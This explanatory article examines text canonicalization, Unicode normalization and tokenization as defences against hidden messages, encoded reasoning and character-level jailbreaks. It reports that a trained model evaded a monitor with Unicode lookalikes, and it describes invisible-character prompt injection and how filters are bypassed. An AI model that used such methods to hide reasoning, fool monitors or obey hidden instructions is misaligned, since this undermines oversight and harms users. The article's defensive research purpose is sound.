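# Canonicalization and normalization of text as a defence in AI safety pipelines

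## What is a canonical form, and why might it make an AI system safer?

A canonical form is the one agreed way of writing something that can be correctly written in several ways. The fractions 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 all stand for the same number, and 1/2 is its canonical form. In a Unix file path, "/./" means the same as "/", so a program that needs to know whether two paths lead to the same file first converts both to a standard form and then compares them. Canonicalization maps every text in a set of equivalent texts to one chosen representative. When the mapping follows fixed rules, such as the Unicode standard's rules for encoding characters, it is usually called normalization.

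Converting a text to canonical form replaces it with a standard version that has the same meaning. If this happens before the text reaches its reader, it removes, as a side effect, anything that depended on which version the writer chose. The writer's choice can carry something that a reader attending only to the meaning would miss, such as a message for a third party or a pattern of characters that disrupts the program reading the text. The overseer does not have to find the hidden content, or even know whether there was any. That is attractive in AI safety, where the overseer may be less capable than the system it oversees.

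### Tokens, reasoning and hidden messages

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Each token has a number, and the model works with these numbers instead of the letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits each string into tokens. Most strings can be split in more than one way, and the split the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization.

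Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or scratchpad, before they answer. These steps help with problems that take several steps to solve, and a human or automated monitor can read them for signs of unwanted behaviour. The monitor learns little if the reasoning is encoded so that the model can use it but readers cannot follow it. In April 2026, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues described models' ability to hide information in this way as nascent in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

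An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that someone adds to a request to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. It often looks like gibberish to a person. Its effect can depend on the exact characters or tokens, so even a modest rewriting might break it.

A covert channel is a way of passing information through a text without the overseer noticing. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, traces the concern to Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to keep a program that holds private data from leaking it through channels that nobody designed for communication. An AI agent that sends messages poses the same problem, because a message can leak data even if it goes to a permitted address and contains no recognizable secret. The older word for this kind of hiding is steganography. Anderson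 and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, distinguish it from cryptography, which conceals a message's content rather than its existence.

A paraphraser is a model instructed to reword a text while keeping its meaning. It covers the cases for which no table of rules exists.

### Standard versions and random versions

A canonicalizing map C takes a text x to a text C(x). C(x) must be equivalent to x, and two texts must have the same output exactly when they are equivalent. Since C(x) is equivalent to x, the two have the same output, so C(C(x)) = C(x), meaning that a second pass changes nothing. A filter that receives the text after one pass and a model that receives it after two therefore get the same text.

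A randomizing transformation, by contrast, picks a version at random from the texts that are equivalent to the original, or nearly so. Equivalent inputs can have different outputs, and applying the transformation again will usually change the text again. The choice should be independent of which version came in, so that someone who sees the output learns what the text meant but nothing about which version the sender picked. Most paraphrasers are randomizing transformations, but imperfect ones, because they tend to keep some of the original phrases.

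The difference between a fixed map and random choice matters against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence. With a fixed map, the attacker can compute C(x) in advance and search for a text that still does harm in its canonical form. With random choice, the attacker can't predict the output, but outputs vary from run to run and are harder to test. A pipeline can also use both in sequence. In Metere's pipeline for outgoing messages, one stage always picks the same representative among synonyms, contracted and full forms, and active and passive voice, and a later stage has a model rephrase the whole message.

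All of this requires a clear definition of "equivalent". Character encodings have one, because a standard lists which sequences count as the same, but equivalence of meaning is much less clear. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, treat synonyms as equivalence classes, so replacing "happy" with "joyful" in a sentence leaves its meaning unchanged. But they group words of "the same or similar meaning". If a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a must be equivalent to c, and this rule does not always hold for similarity. "Happy" is close to "content" and "content" is close to "placid", yet few writers would swap "happy" for "placid". Anyone who builds a canonicalizing map for wording therefore has to decide which words to treat as equivalent in some cases, and some of those decisions will erase distinctions that a reader cares about.

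### How much a choice can carry

Information theory gives a way to count what canonicalization removes. The entropy H(X) of a random text X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. For N equally likely texts it is log₂ N, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. For any canonicalizing map,

H(X) = H(C(X)) + H(X|C(X)).

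The joint entropy of X and C(X) equals both H(X) + H(C(X)|X) and H(C(X)) + H(X|C(X)). Since X determines C(X), H(C(X)|X) is zero, which gives the identity H(X) = H(C(X)) + H(X|C(X)). This step requires C to be deterministic. For a randomizing transformation, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the sender's choice and the output, which measures how much the output reduces a receiver's uncertainty about that choice.

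Canonicalization removes H(X|C(X)), which measures the choice among equivalent versions of a text. H(C(X)) measures the text's content and must remain for the text to be useful. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) uses the same structure, in which the sequence of meanings is a "deterministic coarsening" of the sequence of words and the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

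Niu and Zhang prove that the entropy of the meaning never exceeds the entropy of the text. They want to save bandwidth, since a transmitter that only has to convey the meaning needs fewer bits. A covert sender can hide a message in the bits this would save. Anderson and Petitcolas had already noticed the connection for images and sound, where efficient compression may remove hidden data because the data sits in the redundant part of the signal.

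For example, suppose a short report has eight places where the writer can use either of two synonyms, such as "big" or "large", and each option is equally likely at each place, independently of the others. There are 2⁸ = 256 versions with the same meaning, so the choice of version carries 8 bits. If the report can also be on any of four equally likely topics, the topic adds 2 bits. Then H(X) is 10 bits, H(C(X)) is 2 bits and H(X|C(X)) is 8 bits.

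Always picking the alphabetically earlier synonym reduces the 8 bits carried by synonym choice to 0. Picking by a fair coin toss at each place does the same. With the coin, the output still has 10 bits of entropy, but a receiver learns nothing about the sender from the eight bits that the coin produces. Neither method changes the choice of topic.

A randomizer does worse if it leaves each place alone half the time and chooses the word by coin toss the other half. The receiver then sees the sender's word three times out of four, so each place still carries 1 − h(1/4) ≈ 0.19 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The eight places together carry about 1.5 bits.

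| Treatment of the eight synonyms | Bits left in the wording | Bits left in the topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed choice at each place | 0 | 2 |
| Independent coin toss at each place | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss at each place, half the time | about 1.5 | 2 |

A sender can overcome the noise in the last row by repeating the hidden message many times or protecting it with an error-correcting code. Anderson and Petitcolas describe these standard countermeasures for images, and both would also work in a long enough text. Partial randomization therefore slows a covert channel but does not close it.

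Real writers do not use synonyms equally often. If one word of each pair is used nine times in ten, the entropy per place falls to about 0.47 bits, or 3.8 bits for the whole report. A sender whose text has to pass for ordinary writing must keep to those proportions and can hide only roughly that much, though one who does not mind skewed statistics can still use all 8 bits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) gives low capacity as the main drawback of methods that hide information by rephrasing, since each choice uses up a whole sentence or grammatical structure. Even at 8 bits a report, sending a 128-bit cryptographic key would take sixteen reports.

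Even small leaks can be harmful. Anwar and colleagues point out that one bit can matter a great deal if a decision depends on it, while a large volume of hidden data is useless to a receiver who cannot decode it. Entropy measures how much data could be hidden, not whether anyone is hiding data or what effect it has. That capacity cannot reach zero for an agent that communicates at all because, as Metere observes, the agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

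### Formatting, wording and meaning

The topic survived in the example because it was part of the report's content. Anwar and colleagues classify covert channels in text by where the signal is located, and that location largely determines which transformations could work against them.

A structural channel carries a signal in formatting or character encoding, such as extra spaces, invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look the same on the page. Anderson and Petitcolas relate that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents, apparently had the government's word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words to trace disloyal ministers. A minister who retyped the document with even spacing would have removed the signal without losing any of the content.

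In a wording channel, the signal is in the choice of words or sentence form, while the meaning stays fixed. Anwar and colleagues call this "syntactic" steganography. The eight synonyms are a simple case, and a preference for active over passive sentences would be another. More sophisticated schemes steer a language model's choice of each token so that its output keeps its normal statistics. No table of synonyms will catch these, because the signal is spread over all the wording.

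A meaning channel ("semantic" steganography in the same paper) hides a message in which facts the text includes or how it frames them. In one of the paper's examples, a model that summarizes loan applications conveys the applicant's nationality through the attributes it covers or the general slant of the summary. *Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, extends the point from statements to actions. A model can encode a message in the strategy it adopts for a mathematical problem, the algorithm it implements or the kind of story it writes. A working paraphraser preserves all of these, so it cannot remove the message.

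Some evidence suggests that models can discover such channels without instruction. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Skaf and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on reasoning tasks while a simple pattern-matching monitor checked for banned strings. The model learned to replace banned characters with Unicode lookalikes, and banned words and symbols with equivalents such as "times" for a multiplication sign. Evading a crude filter falls short of developing a private code, but it shows that training pressure can push a model to exploit the choice between equivalent forms.

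Stronger canonicalization treats more texts as equivalent, which moves bits from H(C(X)), the information the map keeps, to H(X|C(X)), the information it discards. Each rewriting stage in Metere's pipeline collapses a wider class of differences than the one before: first invisible characters, then runs of spaces and punctuation, then synonyms and grammatical voice, and then the phrasing as a whole. At the limit, the map would send every text to the same output and close every channel in the text, including the one the user needs. It would start discarding differences that matter long before that point.

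### Where the transformation can go

A transformation can sit at four points in an AI system, and the sender and receiver are different at each.

Canonicalization can be applied to text from a user, a web page or another program before it reaches the model. The threat at this stage is an attacker who crafts input to manipulate the model, such as an adversarial suffix, or who disguises a request so that a filter and the model interpret it differently.

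Canonicalization can also be applied to a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues treat a model with encoded reasoning as both sender and receiver, communicating with itself through its chain of thought. If the hidden content helps the model reach its answers, rewriting the chain to remove that content should make the answers worse, so the rewriting can test for encoded reasoning as well as defend against it.

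When one model's output becomes another's input, the developer may want the two models to cooperate on a task but not to coordinate on anything else. The transformation rewrites the first model's text and passes only the rewritten version to the second.

Fourth, developers often train one model on text from another, so a signal in that text could pass into the new model and outlast any single conversation. Paraphrased data can also help test for encoded reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe a method from Anthropic in which developers train copies of a base model on either a stronger model's original scratchpads or paraphrased versions, then compare their performance. Equal performance is evidence against encoded reasoning, but only if the paraphraser removed any encoding.

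### Prisoners, packets and wardens

Censors rewrote messages long before language models existed. Anderson and Petitcolas mention twentieth-century postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and shifted the hands of watches in shipments. One changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor could disrupt the code without knowing it. In steganography, a censor who alters messages is called an active warden, and one who only reads them is called a passive warden.

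Academic study of the problem dates from 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their messages only if he can read them, and he hopes to insert a forgery. The prisoners therefore need a way to prove that a message is genuine and a way to hide their plans in messages the warden can read. The story disguised a real problem in arms control. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report information such as the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to consider how the other's equipment might secretly send more than the treaty allowed.

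Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the trick with a one-bit example. Suppose that every message has two possible encrypted forms, and that both decrypt to the same text under the warden's key. The warden decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected message and concludes that nothing else is there. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, also notes which form was sent and reads it as a 0 or a 1, as in the synonym example. Digital signatures offered far more room for hidden messages. In the two schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message is about three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message, one third provides authentication, and the last third, which does neither, can carry a hidden message as long as the open one.

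Simmons's warden could not have canonicalized the messages, because he could decrypt them but not encrypt replacements. A canonicalizing defence needs an overseer who can write a valid substitute, and this requirement is hard to meet when the exact form of the text is signed.

Network engineers developed a similar defence. An intrusion detection system watches the traffic into a site for attacks, but it can fail because internet traffic is ambiguous. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe an attacker who sends two conflicting versions of each packet. Some computers keep the first version that arrives and others keep the second, so the monitor cannot determine whether the target received the word "root" or the word "nice". They proposed a traffic normalizer, a device in the traffic's path that resolves each ambiguity before the packets reach the monitor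 or the target. They identified more than 70 normalizations for the internet's basic protocols. The purpose is to make the monitor and the target interpret the traffic in the same way, and this applies directly to a filter that guards a language model.

Handley and colleagues also acknowledged drawbacks to normalization. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many network hops it can travel. An attacker can set the counter so that a packet passes the monitor but expires before reaching the target. A normalizer can prevent this by raising every low counter, but doing so breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring on schedule. They thought engineers tended to underrate the long-term value of preserving such behaviour. They also conceded that if the computers at both ends of a connection are compromised, a normalizer can do little to stop covert communication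 between them.

Around the same time, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory set out to build active wardens for network traffic, believing that detection and response often come too late to prevent damage. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, called their target "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of fidelity that users will still accept but that destroys covert communication. The way to find that level depends on the carrier. Internet protocol specifications define what each field means, and therefore which variations have no meaning. A warden that follows the specification can eliminate certain covert channels completely, whereas adding noise might break the connection. Images have no such specification, so a warden can add noise up to the limit of what people can perceive.

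The character encoding of text has a published standard, so a warden can know in advance which differences are safe to remove. There is no such standard for wording, so it takes experiments to find out how much rewriting a reader or a model will tolerate.

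## What does Unicode normalization remove, and what does it leave behind?

Unicode, the standard for encoding text on computers, gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number. The Latin letter a is U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is U+0430. Programs compare the numbers, so a filter that searches for a word in Latin letters will miss a copy with one Cyrillic letter in it.

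Many characters have more than one correct encoding. A writer can encode ç as a single code point or as a c followed by a combining cedilla, a mark that attaches to the letter before it. The two versions look the same, so the choice between them can carry a hidden bit, just as the choice between "big" and "large" can. Unicode normalization removes that bit. It does not replace the Cyrillic а with the Latin a it resembles, so engineers who want to catch look-alikes have to add steps that use a looser definition of equivalence.

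### The four forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), also known as Unicode Standard Annex 15, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences stand for the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. Examples are the two encodings of ç, and the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and links characters that have the same identity but may look or behave differently, such as the ligature ﬁ and the two letters f and i, or the superscript ⁵ and an ordinary 5. It also links normal Latin letters to their full-width versions, which are as wide as a Chinese character.

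All four normalization forms first break each character into its parts, repeatedly if necessary. They then sort the combining marks into a fixed order, so that a q with one dot above and one below has a single encoding whichever dot the writer typed first. NFD stops there, while NFC then joins letters and marks into single code points wherever the standard allows it. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC, but they also replace characters with their compatibility equivalents, which is what the K stands for.

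| Form | Equivalence it uses | Result for é | Result for ﬁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | e + accent | ﬁ |
| NFC | canonical | é | ﬁ |
| NFKD | compatibility | e + accent | f + i |
| NFKC | compatibility | é | f + i |

Each form is a canonicalizing map in the strict sense. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that later versions of the standard will normalize existing characters in the same way. None of the forms changes ASCII, the 128 characters that include unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation.

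Joining normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. If one string ends in the letter a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each can be in NFC, but the joined string is not, because NFC replaces that pair with the single character â. A program that builds a prompt from instructions, a retrieved document and a user's message should therefore normalize the finished prompt, even if it has already normalized each part.

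### Invisible characters and look-alikes

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape of their own. The zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring characters connect. The tag characters include an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character, so a writer can use them to hide a whole English sentence in a text. The AWS post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email that looks ordinary but contains a hidden instruction to delete the inbox. An assistant asked to summarize the email might carry out the instruction.

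Normalization leaves all these characters in place, so a pipeline needs a separate step to delete them. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and a filter that deletes a complete character from between two stray halves can join them into a new tag character. A filter that makes only one pass therefore fails the requirement that C(C(x)) = C(x) and leaves a security hole. AWS recommends repeating the deletion until nothing changes.

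For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a "skeleton" for every string. For left-to-right text, a program computes it in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the characters that software does not normally display.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a representative of all the characters that look like it.
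4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. "Paypal" in Latin letters shares a skeleton with a version that uses Cyrillic а's, and "scope" shares one with a string made entirely of Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not meant for display and likens them to hash codes, which programs use to compare items. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* likewise describes the consortium's list of about 6,565 look-alikes as a tool for detection rather than normalization. Many AI pipelines nevertheless use such a list, or a shorter one, to rewrite the text itself.

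NFKC and the look-alike list map some characters differently, so the order in which they run can affect the result. NFKC turns the old long s, ſ, into s because it is a variant of that letter, while the look-alike list turns it into f because it looks more like an f. "Congreſs" becomes "Congress" if NFKC runs first and "Congrefs" if the look-alike mapping runs first.

### A worked example

An example string appears on the screen as "fish taco" and has ten code points. Its first character is the ligature ﬁ, the t is full-width, and the c is the Cyrillic letter с. A zero-width space sits between the s and the h, and an invisible tag letter x is at the end. The table shows these five unusual characters at each stage, from left to right.

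| Character | Code point | After NFC | After NFKC | After deleting invisible characters | After mapping look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligature ﬁ | U+FB01 | ﬁ | f + i | f + i | f + i |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | still there | still there | gone | gone |
| Full-width ｔ | U+FF54 | ｔ | t | t | t |
| Cyrillic с | U+0441 | с | с | с | Latin c |
| Tag letter x | U+E0078 | still there | still there | gone | gone |
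| Length of the string | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

NFC changes nothing, because the string contains no canonically equivalent alternatives. NFKC changes only the ligature and the full-width letter, and the string grows by one code point because the ligature becomes two letters. After the deletion step the string has nine characters and looks like "fish taco", but a search for that phrase fails until the look-alike mapping replaces the Cyrillic с.

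A program that deletes zero-width spaces after applying NFC may need to normalize the text again. If a zero-width space stands between an e and a combining accent, NFC cannot join them. Deleting the space puts the e and the accent next to each other, so the text is no longer in NFC.

### How models respond to unusual characters

Hidden text is dangerous only if a model can read it and acts on it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was written in either tag characters or a binary code made from two zero-width characters. Some prompts included a hint about the hidden text, and in half the conditions the model could run Python code. Graves graded 8,308 responses.

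Without a hint or code execution, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With code execution alone, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and encoding. With both a hint and code execution, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

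An attacker who controls only a web page or an email usually can't add a hint to the system prompt, so the high rates mostly measure what a model can decode when told to. Graves points out that an attacker may have more control in multi-agent systems, where a malicious plugin can supply its own description. The results still support deleting tag characters from untrusted text, since an agent that can run code can decode them.

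Two studies of harmful requests written in unusual characters reached very different conclusions. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested seven open models with 15 kinds of alteration in more than 2,800 attempts. Attacks using zero-width characters succeeded 54.2% of the time, and those using letters from other scripts 58.7%. Base64, which writes any data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, succeeded 64.3% of the time. Average success rates ranged from 18.5% for gpt-oss 20B to 85.5% for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023.

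*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) reported a test with a finer grading scheme. A language model generated 300 harmful requests, and fixed rules rewrote each one in six other ways, for a total of 2,100 prompts. Five open-weight models answered them: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. A larger model sorted the 10,500 responses into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. A human reviewer agreed with 93 of 100 labels chosen at random.

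| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emoji added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Several alterations combined | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

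None of the alterations made the models more dangerous on average. Where harmful compliance fell steeply, it was mainly because the models could not read the request. Of the 343 harmful responses to plain text, 299 became comprehension failures when the same request was encoded in Base64. Mistral 7B answered one Base64 request with a recipe for tomato sauce and another with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. When requests contained look-alike letters, Llama 3.1 8B wrote Cyrillic text in 23 of its 300 responses.

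This may explain much of the conflict with Sarabamoun, who reported that attacks with encoded text succeeded against Mistral 7B 90% of the time. Maddula found that the same model misunderstood 96.7% of the Base64 requests. Sarabamoun graded responses mainly by keywords, with a manual check of unclear cases. This method can count a fluent answer to the wrong question as compliance. Sarabamoun's 2025 results also come from only ten base prompts and include no success rate for the unaltered requests, so they do not show how much the special characters added. Maddula's figures seem the better guide to what these models do, but the models are small and each prompt ran only once. Some rewrites also added emoji or a question frame along with the alteration listed in the table, and no harmless prompts were tested for comparison.

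Harmful compliance differed widely between models, which the pooled rates don't show. Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful responses and complied with 91% of the plain requests. For the other four models together, the published figures imply that harmful compliance was about 5.8% on plain text and under 1% on requests with emoji or invisible characters. The odd formatting may have triggered more refusals, or the added question frame may have lowered the rate.

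Either way, these results complicate the case for normalizing a model's input. Mapping the look-alike letters back to Latin before the models read them would probably have raised the number of harmful responses from 253 towards the 343 for plain text, because the models would have understood more of the requests. Normalization also makes requests easier for a filter to read, but it improves safety only if the filter blocks the readable version or the model refuses it.

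### Filters with and without normalization

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, and found that changing the characters in malicious prompts often made the filters miss them.

The most direct measurement for a safety filter comes from *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), which presents a classifier for five kinds of harmful content in Polish. A cleaning step, applied to each incoming text without retraining the classifier, prevented about two-thirds of the cases in which disguised text changed the classifier's decision. It also raised the average score on disguised text across the five categories by 6.9 percentage points. The test did not include an adaptive attacker, who would look for characters that the cleaning step misses.

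More detailed evidence comes from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a document. Many work in a similar way to safety filters and are sensitive to the same character changes. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts then escaped a detector. The rate was still 41% after NFKC, but fell to 2% after a table of common look-alikes was used to convert the letters to Latin. NFKC did not help because, as with the Cyrillic с in the worked example, no compatibility equivalence links Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

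Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on altered human writing as well as altered machine writing, which revealed an error that most earlier tests could not have found. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents as machine-written, flagged 98.5% of them once they contained zero-width characters. Cleaning brought the rate back to 1% and restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. A safety filter might make a similar mistake with harmless text copied from a web page along with its invisible characters, so cleaning may reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks.

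Look-alike characters were harder to reverse, and the more complete table gave worse results. Shill and Nandi compared the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 mappings to ASCII, with a table of 47 mappings chosen to fit the attack. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the small table removed 61.8%. But the small table restored detection to 86–104% of its normal rate, compared with 80–105% for the full list, and did less harm to ordinary documents.

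| Effect on unaltered documents | 47 mappings | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list is worse because it merges characters that ordinary English keeps apart. For example, it can turn a capital I into a lowercase l. The small table covers too few characters. It missed one Cyrillic version of the capital I, even though it was designed around a known attack. An adaptive attacker could search for more gaps, so the choice of table is a trade-off between damaging legitimate text and leaving openings for an attacker.

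### What the cleaning costs

NFC loses almost no information, since most text on the web is already in that form and canonically equivalent characters should look the same. NFKC can change a text's meaning. It turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and 1¼ into 11⁄4, which looks like eleven quarters. It also replaces the script letter ℋ with an ordinary H, although a mathematical text may use the two for different things. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and likens them to converting everything to capitals, which is useful for some comparisons but not always harmless.

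Some pipelines go further than NFKC. The pipeline for detecting machine-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) also removes combining marks, so "résumé" becomes "resume". The paper found that such cleaning helps when a detector is in use but does harm when applied to the training data.

Deleting every invisible character damages text in several languages and breaks some emoji. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" has an unacceptable shape in Sinhala without its joiner. Many emoji combine several symbols with joiners, so deleting the joiners splits a family emoji into separate people. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that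 identify the region, so after deletion all three become plain black flags.

A filter could delete joiners and non-joiners more selectively, keeping them only in contexts where they are likely to make a visible difference. The Unicode Consortium lists these contexts for identifiers such as user names and variable names. One is a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example. This filter would still leave a small covert channel, because the Consortium's rules also allow some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without one. Tag characters are easier to handle, since deleting them loses only three flags and a few similar emoji.

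Look-alike mapping does the most harm to text that is not in English. For example, it turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into the English word "cop". One remedy is to change only words that mix alphabets. This would catch "paypal" written with Cyrillic а's and leave "сор" unchanged, but it would miss "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Context can help in such cases. The Unicode Consortium notes that in web addresses, an all-Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable under a Cyrillic domain ending but suspicious under ".com".

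Converting text to skeletons can corrupt program code, even in plain ASCII, because it replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase l. The line "x1 = 1" becomes "xl = l", which is a different program, and two variables called x1 and xl would merge into one. Two characters can also share a prototype through a chain of lookalikes, even if nobody would mistake one for the other. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this sometimes makes the test too inclusive, and says that measuring how close two characters are would take much more computation and better data.

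These drawbacks matter most when the cleaned text replaces the original, and less when only the filter uses the cleaned copy. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking the raw and normalized versions side by side.

### Beyond the reach of character rules

Many attacks require no unusual characters. Replacing letters with digits and symbols, sometimes called leetspeak, uses only ASCII, so all four normalization forms leave it unchanged. Misspellings that use only ASCII also pass through. A rule that turned every 3 into an e would corrupt ordinary numbers, and a table can't be used to determine whether an unfamiliar spelling is a disguise, a mistake or a name.

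Base64 and other encodings need a decoder. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that make payments. Its input scanner detected instructions disguised with look-alikes, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed those in Base64 or URL encoding (the percent signs and digits found in web addresses). The paper suggests decoding such text before the scan and repeating until nothing changes, since one encoding can contain another. But a decoder has to guess which strings to decode. The English word "test" is also valid Base64, and decoding it gives three meaningless bytes.

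Normalization does even less against rewording. In tests by Shill and Nandi, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut one leading detector's detection rate for machine-written documents from 74% to 30%. Cleaning the text did not restore detection of any document, because the synonyms were normal words in normal letters and left nothing to correct.

The same limit applies to covert channels. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid short messages in the output of two language models by three methods: invisible characters, choice of synonyms, and a code that controlled which of several likely tokens the model produced next. They then applied NFC and deleted all format characters, the Unicode category that includes zero-width and tag characters. In a matched set of 104 messages for each method, this destroyed every message in invisible characters but left every message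 in the other two channels intact, because those channels carry the message in the wording.

All four normalization forms also leave an ASCII adversarial suffix unchanged. Any defence against it has to work on something other than the characters, such as how the tokenizer divides them or how the prompt is worded.

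## Does it matter how a string is cut into tokens?

The same string can be split into tokens in different ways, and a language model receives each split as a different input. The choice of split can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. It can also disrupt an adversarial suffix that Unicode normalization leaves intact.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models today use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). It builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text as follows:

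1. Split the sample into single bytes, which for plain English means one per letter, and make these the first tokens.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often.
3. Add the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, record a merge rule for it, and replace the pair wherever it occurs in the sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merge rules in the order in which it learned them.

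Suppose the sample contains "cat" five times, "hat" four times and "cap" three times. The most common pair is a + t, with nine occurrences, so the first rule creates the token "at". The pair c + at then occurs five times and h + at four times, so the next two rules create "cat" and "hat". The table shows how a tokenizer with these three rules encodes "chat", which is not in the sample.

| Step | Tokens |
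|---|---|
| Split into letters | c, h, a, t |
| Rule 1: a + t | c, h, at |
| Rule 2: c + at | c, h, at (no change, because c and at are not neighbours) |
| Rule 3: h + at | c, hat |

The tokenizer always produces [c, hat] for "chat", so that is the word's canonical tokenization. But [c, h, at] and [c, h, a, t] also consist of tokens from the vocabulary and decode to "chat". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives an example from a real vocabulary: the Llama 3 tokenizer divides "penguin" into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] is equally valid.

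The number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, or 2,048 for a twelve-letter word. The real number is lower because the vocabulary does not contain every fragment. Developers normally train a model on only one of these tokenizations, the canonical one.

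### Two opposite defences

One defence decodes incoming tokens to text and encodes the text again, which converts every tokenization of a string to the canonical one. This is a canonicalizing map in the strict sense, where two token sequences are equivalent exactly when they decode to the same string. Re-encoding leaves the text unchanged but removes everything that a sender could hide in the choice of tokens.

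Geh and colleagues consider re-encoding a complete solution only if no two tokens decode to the same string, and most deployed tokenizers fail that condition. In Gemma 2, for example, two token numbers both stand for the letter q, and the vocabulary has 8,381 such pairs. Llama 3 has 309,862. These duplicates seem less serious for safety than Geh and colleagues suggest. Re-encoding cannot recover which of the two tokens the sender used, but a defender wants to discard that information anyway, and the model still receives the canonical token.

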